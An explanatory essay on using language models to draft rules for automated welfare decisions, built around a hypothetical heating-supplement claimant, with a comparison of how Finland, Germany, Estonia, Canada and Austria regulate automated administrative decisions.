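Some disagreements remain even when everyone has read the right provisions. Section 12(c) of the imaginary heating supplement requires a person to "live alone", and Mrs Doyle's grandson sleeps at her house three nights a week. Suppose two programmers, or two language models, code those words separately:

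- Main-home version: a person lives alone if nobody else has the address as their main home.
- Overnight version: a person lives alone if nobody else slept at the address on four or more nights of the fortnight.

A lawyer could defend either version. In ordinary English, a regular guest does not live at the house they visit, which supports the main-home version. The overnight version fits the supplement's likely purpose of helping people who have nobody to share the heating bill with, but its weak point is that the programmer made up the number four.

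Everyone in these test cases is over 67 and earned $820.

| Who else uses the home | Main-home version | Overnight version |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | $50 | $50 |
| A son who has moved in | Nothing | Nothing |
| A grandson who stayed six nights but has his main home elsewhere | $50 | Nothing |
| A lodger who was away for the whole fortnight | Nothing | $50 |

An agency that tested only people with no visitors and people with a permanent housemate would conclude that both versions were correct, even though they give different results for Mrs Doyle.

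Software can find the cases where the two versions disagree. One version depends on whether somebody else has their main home there, and the other on whether somebody else slept there on four or more nights. They disagree when one answer is yes and the other is no, which happens in two of the four possible combinations. With 30 yes-or-no facts there would be more than a billion combinations, so researchers use a SAT solver, a program that searches for combinations meeting a stated condition without trying every one.

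In *By Their Fruits You Will Know Them*, Vernie and Grabmair (2026) applied this method to ten provisions of EU law, each coded by nine language models. A solver listed the combinations on which two versions disagreed, and another model turned a selection into short stories for a lawyer to consider. The models split evenly over whether the AI Act bans a law enforcement system that uses biometric data to categorise people by race, and legal commentators also disagree about this.

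Versions with very similar structures still disagreed on many cases. Graus found the same with the Dutch rules, where one program about wind turbine noise looked much like the official version but gave the same answer in only 30 per cent of scenarios. A reviewer who compares two versions by eye can therefore miss many disagreements. The solver also has a weakness, because it depends on correctly matching terms that mean the same thing in the two versions. Vernie and Grabmair used a language model to match them and could not measure how often it was right.

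Agreement between versions is less informative than disagreement, since several coders can overlook the same problem. In the bankruptcy experiment, student loans could be cancelled if repaying them would cause "undue hardship", which American courts assess using two competing tests. None of the nine programmer-only teams realised the phrase was ambiguous. Six asked users whether they had undue hardship, and two copied a definition from disability law.

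### Proving that the rules have a chosen property

A formal proof can cover every possible input, including those nobody thought to test. The agency states a property that the rules should always have, and software either proves it or looks for a counterexample.

For the heating supplement, the agency might want to prove that everyone it decides to pay receives more than zero. This holds for people who qualify under section 12, because they earned at most $900 and the rate at $900 is $10. But section 14 lets the department pay people who earned more, and the formula in section 13 gives them nothing at $920 and minus $40 at $1,000. The fault is in the Act, so a lawyer who compared the code with the Act line by line would find the two matched.

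*LLM-Assisted Formalization Enables Deterministic Detection of Statutory Inconsistency* (2025) describes a similar exercise on US tax law. GPT-4o struggled to find a known inconsistency without expert guidance. A logic program could detect the inconsistency reliably once people had turned the law into formal rules with a model's help.

Somebody still has to choose the right property. "Higher earnings never increase the payment" is true of section 13 but false of the US earned income tax credit, which rises with earnings before it falls. *An LLM Agentic Approach for Legal-Critical Software* (2025) uses the credit as one of six tests of tax software written by language models. A proof about payments also cannot establish whether Mrs Doyle lives alone.

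### What the arrangement saves

If an ordinary rule engine makes the decisions, the model's inconsistency matters only while the agency is drafting the rules. GPT-5.1 may write five different programs in five attempts, but the agency approves one and keeps it. Mrs Doyle's reviewer can then trace the decision, rerun it and check the stored versions, just as with hand-written rules, even if the vendor has retired the model.

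There is good reason to keep the model out of individual decisions as well. In *Know Your Limits* (2026), language models reasoning over text already translated into formal logic still reached different conclusions from a solver. The solver gave more cautious answers, often that there was not enough information. In a benefits system, the engine should ask the officer a question when this happens.

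Careful checking may use up much of the time that language models save. In a small test in *Implementing Computational Law in Wolfram Language for the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a reviewer checked an early-2024 model's translation of four legal statements and didn't notice three failures until preparing the paper. The Georgetown researchers said it was unclear how much effort language models would save, and thought work might move from programmers to policy analysts.

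### What still needs a person

No check described here can establish which version of "lives alone" is correct. *Toward Robust Legal Text Formalization into Defeasible Deontic Logic using LLMs* (2025) points out that every encoding is an interpretation, and that in some countries only the courts can interpret a law authoritatively. Australian courts cannot advise an agency in advance because they decide only actual disputes. The agency can get legal advice, publish the reading it has chosen and ask Parliament to define the term. Comparing versions at least brings the choice to a lawyer's attention before the first refusal, which is better than leaving it to whoever wrote the code.

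Discretion is harder to deal with. A language model could easily turn "special circumstances" in section 14 into a list that includes illness, bereavement and a broken boiler. An engine that refused everyone whose problem was not on the list would fetter the discretion, however sensible the list was. In the bankruptcy experiment, the law students all recognised that "undue hardship" was ambiguous, but five of the six mixed teams still coded strict versions of the courts' tests because clear rules suited the software. The sixth team's program referred the user to a lawyer. An engine can similarly send every section 14 request to an official.

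Finally, the rules need facts, many of which arrive as ordinary prose. Suppose the note of Mrs Doyle's telephone call reads, "Grandson stops over when his mum works nights." The overnight version needs a number. If the agency uses a language model to supply it, the model again influences the individual decision, and the engine will apply the rules correctly even if the number is wrong. The trace should show the sentence beside the number, so that an officer can see that the note doesn't state a number and ring Mrs Doyle to ask.

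## Laws that limit or admit learned models: Finland, Germany, Estonia and Canada

Some legislatures have already decided whether a learned model may make an official decision. Finland allows full automation only with rules that a person has written in advance, so a language model could at most help to draft them. In Germany, the answer depends mainly on whether the decision involves discretion. Estonia's parliament voted in June 2026 for a law that treats all software alike, and Canada imposes more duties on systems that could do more harm.

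### Finland's insistence on written rules

Finnish agencies automated decisions before seeking legal authority to do so. In November 2019 the deputy parliamentary ombudsman found the tax administration's automated decisions unlawful because no sufficiently precise statute governed them. *Hallituksen esitys eduskunnalle julkisen hallinnon automaattista päätöksentekoa koskevaksi lainsäädännöksi* (Suomen hallitus, 2022), the government's explanation of the law that followed, also describes four earlier bills that would have allowed automated decisions in particular fields. Parliament's constitutional committee found the limits in all four too vague. Finnish officials are personally responsible for the lawfulness of what they do, and one of the committee's main concerns was that it was unclear who would be responsible for a decision that no official had made.

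Parliament solved this by making officials answer for the rules, in a law it approved in February 2023 (Eduskunta, *Eduskunnan vastaus EV 303/2022 vp*). Section 53e of the Administrative Procedure Act lets an agency decide a case without a person checking the result, but only if nothing in the case calls for individual judgment or an official has already assessed the parts that do. The decision must also rest on "processing rules", which the Information Management Act defines as rules that a natural person has drawn up in advance to steer the processing.

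Under this law, an officer could decide whether Mrs Doyle lives alone, enter the answer, and leave the rest of her claim for a heating supplement to a rule engine. Refusing her automatically would be harder than paying her automatically, because someone who fails the earnings test may still qualify under section 14 due to special circumstances, and an official would have to consider those.

The definition clearly excludes a language model that decides claims itself. A fitted formula is a closer case, because an official could type its few numbers into the software in advance, but it would probably fail too. The agency must also document its rules clearly enough to show that they are lawful, and nobody could show that it is lawful to deduct 0.9 points when a second adult appears at Mrs Doyle's address.

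It is also unclear whether an official who checks and approves a language model's draft has "drawn up" the rules. The law's purpose suggests that approval should be enough, since a named official would then be responsible for the content, but the wording points more towards a human author.

### What a Finnish agency must publish and keep

A Finnish agency must adopt a deployment decision and publish it on its website before switching on an automated system. The deployment decision gives the legal basis and reasons for automating, lists the documents behind it, identifies who made it, and includes a contact for questions. If the agency later changes the system enough to raise doubt about whether it still meets the legal conditions, it must adopt a new deployment decision. The agency must also tell everyone whose case the system decides that the decision was automated and where to find the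 deployment decision.

In documenting its rules, the agency must also show how it prevents discrimination, establishes the facts, hears the person affected and gives reasons. Someone whose job is to check that the rules are lawful must approve each document. For at least five years after a case, the agency must be able to show which rules it used to decide the case and at which stages a human took part. It must also name the people responsible for testing the system and for handling errors, who are subject to the criminal law on misconduct in office.

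Under these duties, one of the officials behind Robodebt would have had to approve averaging as lawful after the department's own lawyers had advised that it wasn't. But the Finnish law could not have stopped an official who was willing to do so, because it permits any rule engine that has the required paperwork. It also requires agencies to show which rules they applied, but not to keep old versions of the software running, so a reviewer might have to work through the old rules by hand.

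Anyone who receives an automated decision must be able to ask the agency to reconsider all of it, free of charge, and a computer may not decide that request. If the law offers no such review for a type of decision, the agency may automate only decisions that grant what the person asked for and affect nobody else.

A Finnish reviewer can change or annul the decision, a power Australia's aged care reviewers lack. That power has little to do with whether the system uses written rules.

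### Finland reconsiders

The Finnish government has promised to allow official decisions made with the help of AI. In December 2025 the justice ministry set up a study of the legal conditions for this. The study's founding document, Oikeusministeriö's *Tekoälyn hyödyntäminen hallintomenettelyssä* (2025), confirms that agencies have taken the 2023 law to rule out any AI system that works more or less autonomously. The study covers every stage of a case and includes the question of whether AI that only helps an official before the decision needs new rules. An interim report with examples from agencies is due by the end of 2026, and the study runs for another year after that. The government will consider whether to prepare a bill only after the study ends.

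Agencies do not seem to be in a hurry to use AI in decision-making. During an earlier project on obstacles to digitisation, they had not yet expressed much concrete need for it.

The rules on advice are changing faster. Since May 2023, Finnish agencies have been allowed to run a chatbot for the public only if they verify the content of its advice beforehand, which excludes many uses of generative AI. A June 2026 bill, Suomen hallitus' *Hallituksen esitys eduskunnalle laiksi digitaalisten palvelujen tarjoamisesta annetun lain muuttamisesta* (2026), would remove this condition. The government argues that advice consists of ordinary language, and that human-written rules alone cannot adequately steer the technology that produces it. It expects agencies to choose and check the source material in advance instead.

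Under the bill, an agency would have to assess how likely wrong answers are, what harm they could do, and whether the service might discriminate. It would then have to monitor the service and promptly correct any fault that endangered people's rights. It would also have to tell people that they were not talking to a human, and let them save the conversation or ask for a person. The government wants the law to take effect on 1 January 2027 or soon afterwards.

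Bad advice can do as much damage as a wrongful refusal. Suppose a chatbot tells Mrs Doyle that nobody with more than $900 on a payroll report can get the supplement. She never applies, so she has no decision to challenge. If the chatbot promised her money that the law did not allow, she could not hold the agency to that promise, because Finnish law protects people's reliance on official advice only when the advice was lawful. The saved conversation would at least show what the chatbot had told her.

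Demokraatti's *Lakineuvostolta kritiikkiä hoitotarpeen arvioinnin automatisoinnille* (2026) reports on a Finnish draft bill that would let software assess whether patients need care and how urgently. Patients could always ask a health professional for an assessment instead. The council that reviews draft laws told the government to examine more closely how errors would affect patients' safety and legal rights.

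### Germany's test of discretion

Section 35a of Germany's Administrative Procedure Act, in force since 2017, lets an agency issue a decision entirely by automatic means if a legal provision permits it and the law leaves neither discretion nor a "margin of judgment". The section does not distinguish between written rules and learned models. A margin of judgment exists where the courts largely accept an agency's own assessment, as they do with some examination marks. Most vague terms leave no such margin, because a court can decide for itself what they mean. A term such as "lives alone" would therefore probably not prevent automation.

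Section 35a would in principle let a learned model make the decision, but only where the law dictates the result. In those cases a rule engine can usually calculate the same result and leave a trace. A learned model would be more useful for establishing the facts, for example by reading Mrs Doyle's payslip, but the test of discretion sets no standard for how reliably it must read.

Most German welfare benefits come under a different provision, section 31a of the tenth book of the Social Code. It permits full automation if there is no reason for an official to handle the individual case. It also requires the agency to consider relevant facts that the person supplies and that the automatic procedure would miss.

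That duty could help people more than an explanation of their score. If Mrs Doyle wrote on her claim that $100 of her earnings was holiday pay from an earlier fortnight, the agency would have to take it into account even if the software had no field for it. The woman in the Idaho example, whose seizures did not fit any box on the form, needed a rule like this. The duty works only if a person or reliable software notices what people have written.

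### Estonia's neutral rule

Estonia's parliament passed an amendment to the Administrative Procedure Act on 17 June 2026 by 46 votes to 7, with two abstentions, according to Riigikogu's *Protokoll nr 110* (2026). Whether the new section 7¹ applies depends on whether a person acting for the agency directly intervened, not on the kind of software. An agency may automate a decision that requires discretion only if a special law allows it and sets the procedure.

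The draft had applied the same restriction to undefined legal terms, such as "lives alone", that somebody has to interpret. In committee minutes from 4 June (Riigikogu, 2026), the justice ministry's Illimar Pärnamägi called this too restrictive because it could block automation where it was feasible. The conservative party Isamaa wanted a stricter rule that would forbid automation whenever an agency exercised discretion or interpreted an undefined term. The committee rejected that proposal by six votes to one and limited the restriction to discretion.

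The committee's choice is reasonable for a rule engine. The agency picks one meaning of "lives alone", a lawyer can find it in the rules, and it applies to everyone until a court disagrees. A language model might interpret the words afresh in each letter, counting the grandson's visits in one case and his postal address in the next. A law that treats rule engines and language models alike doesn't account for this difference. Isamaa's ban would have prevented the problem, but it would also have required an official for many routine claims.

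Estonians involved in a case have a right to personal contact with someone acting for the agency and a right to be heard, and the agency must tell them so. According to the survey of foreign law in the Finnish government's bill, an Estonian ministry study examined in 2020 whether the state could make people communicate with a robot without violating their dignity. Mrs Doyle could use the right to personal contact to explain her holiday pay, but it would help her less if the person she spoke to could not find out why the model had proposed a refusal.

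The committee also spent much of its meeting on electronic seals. An Estonian car tax decision exists first as data in a register, and the system adds a seal when someone downloads it as a document. The ministry thought existing law was sufficient, but Supreme Court judges wanted an explicit requirement, and the committee added one for automated decisions, except where an agency may notify people informally. A seal identifies the agency that issued a document and helps to reveal later changes, but it cannot replace an audit trail because it doesn't record how the agency reached the decision.

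The law faculty at the University of Tartu criticised an earlier draft in *Arvamus eelnõule "Haldusmenetluse seaduse ja avaliku teabe seaduse muutmise seadus"* (Tartu Ülikool, 2026). It told the ministry that the official explanation paid too little attention to the effects on fundamental rights, and that the draft did not distinguish between types of decision. The final restriction on discretion partly addresses the second objection.

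Austria is moving in the same direction. Until now, a person has had to approve every formal decision there. *Österreich erlaubt Bescheide ohne Menschen* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that on 23 September 2026 the lower house voted to let agencies issue written decisions fully automatically, using either rules or AI. The state secretary for digitalisation, Alexander Pröll, gave fee notices and general subsidies as examples. *Nationalrat schafft rechtliche Grundlagen für KI in Verwaltungsverfahren* (APA-OTS, 2026) adds that the law also provides for benefits that people receive without applying. Automating these benefits carries less risk than automating refusals, though someone the system overlooks may never find out. After the vote, the law still needed the upper house's approval.

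### Canada's impact levels

Canada's Treasury Board, a cabinet committee, issued the Directive on Automated Decision-Making to federal departments. The directive has been in effect since 2019 and covers systems that assist or replace an official's judgment, whether they use rule engines, regressions or neural networks.

A department first completes an Algorithmic Impact Assessment, a questionnaire about the system, its data and the people it affects, and publishes the result. The score places the system at one of four levels:

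| Level | Likely effects of the decision | Who may make the final decision | Outside review |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | Little or none, brief and reversible | The system | None required |
| II | Moderate, short-term and probably reversible | The system | At least one expert |
| III | High and hard to reverse | A person | At least one expert |
| IV | Very high and irreversible | A person | At least two experts |

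The duty to explain grows in the same way. At the lowest level, a department can describe common results on its website, but at the higher levels it must send an explanation with every refusal. Unlike Finland's ban or Estonia's neutrality, this saves effort where little is at stake.

A system's impact level depends largely on the department's own answers to the questionnaire. If they add up to 54 per cent of the maximum impact score, the system is Level III and a person must make the final decision. But if the department also earns at least 80 per cent of the points available for precautions, such as consulting experts and checking its data, the method reduces the impact score by 15 per cent. The system then drops to Level II and may make the decision without a person. These precautions make mistakes less likely, but they don't reduce the harm to someone wrongly refused a benefit.

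The Treasury Board has revised the directive several times. In 2023 it extended the rules to decisions about federal employees and required departments to publish summaries of expert reviews. It revised the directive again in June 2025 and gave departments a year to bring existing systems into line.

The evidence on compliance is discouraging. In April 2024 Joanna Redden of Western University published a register of nearly 300 uses of automated tools by the federal government, when departments had published only 18 impact assessments. The gap overstates the number of breaches, because the register included trials and tools that make no decisions about people, and the directive did not cover systems from before April 2020. Still, outsiders had to compile the register from news reports, parliamentary papers and freedom of information requests, which suggests that the official assessments were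 a poor guide to what departments were using.

Applicants also have less to rely on than in Finland. The directive sets rules for departments, and a department that ignores them faces mainly internal consequences. Canadian courts can still overturn an unfair or unreasonable decision under the general law.

### One proposed refusal under the four systems

Suppose a learned model recommends refusing Mrs Doyle's claim. The agency could send the refusal automatically or have an official sign it first. The table shows how each country's special rules on automation would apply if it had her heating supplement.

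| | The refusal goes out automatically | An official signs the proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Finland | Unlawful, because nobody wrote the rules in advance | Allowed, without a deployment decision or notice of automation |
| Germany | Allowed under benefits law if nothing calls for an official, but her note about holiday pay might | Allowed, outside the rule on full automation |
| Estonia | Allowed on the earnings test, but a special law must permit the system to decide on special circumstances | Allowed, probably outside section 7¹ |
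| Canada | Allowed at Levels I and II | Allowed, and the directive applies at every level |

If an official signed the refusal in any of the three European countries, Mrs Doyle would still have her ordinary rights to reasons and to challenge it, but the special rules would mostly no longer apply. It would matter a great deal how carefully the official had considered her claim, and she would have trouble finding that out.

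Canada's four levels would matter more if the refusal were automatic. Losing fifty dollars a fortnight might seem moderate and reversible, which would put the system at Level II. But the loss could be serious for someone who cannot heat the house in January, and a later repayment would not undo the harm. The department scores the system as a whole, so it needs to consider the people a refusal would hurt most.

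### Whether a ban protects people or relocates the model

The case for Finland's ban is that it keeps the older safeguards meaningful. An agency can show which rules decided a case only if there were rules, and an official can vouch for their lawfulness only if they are readable. If the agency later discovers an error, it can find the faulty rule and the cases it affected. To permit learned models, Finland would have to find substitutes for all of these safeguards, and the justice ministry has good reason to study them first.

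Critics can reply that the ban only keeps learned models out of decisions that no official signs. If a rule engine refuses Mrs Doyle because she earned more than $900, the 2023 law requires a published deployment decision, a notice, named officials and a five-year record. If a language model drafts the same refusal and an official approves it after 40 seconds, the law requires none of these. It therefore demands more paperwork for the system that is easier to check. Britain's asylum summaries and Nevada's draft rulings would both fall outside the Finnish rules because an official signs the decision.

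Personal responsibility closes some of the gap, because the official who signs a decision remains answerable for it. When one official decides a case on the basis of another's preparation, Finland's constitution also makes the preparer responsible for the result unless they record their dissent. If a language model takes over the preparation, the deciding official may be the only person who can be held to account, and may know less about the file than a colleague who had prepared it by hand would.

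European law also makes it harder to avoid the ban by having an official sign off on the model's decisions. If Finnish officials approved nearly every refusal a model proposed, a claimant could rely on the SCHUFA ruling to argue that the model was really deciding, without the legal basis that Article 22 of the GDPR requires. But she would need figures on how often officials disagreed with the model, and the 2023 law does not require the agency to tell her that it used a model.

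The shift into assistance is so far a prediction. The Finnish documents do not report that agencies have avoided the rules by having officials sign decisions that learned models helped produce, and agencies' limited demand for AI suggests that this was not yet a large problem when the ministry began its study. The incentive to do so is still predictable, especially now that a language model can write a convincing refusal in seconds.

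Finland could remove the incentive without lifting the ban. It could require notice, a named official and a lasting record whenever a learned model scores a person or drafts a decision about them. Canada's directive already covers such systems because its definition is broader. The duties would have to depend on whether the output could affect the result, so that a spelling checker would not need a deployment decision. The official who signed Mrs Doyle's refusal would have to tell her that a model had proposed it, and her lawyer would know to ask whether the model had seen the payslip.
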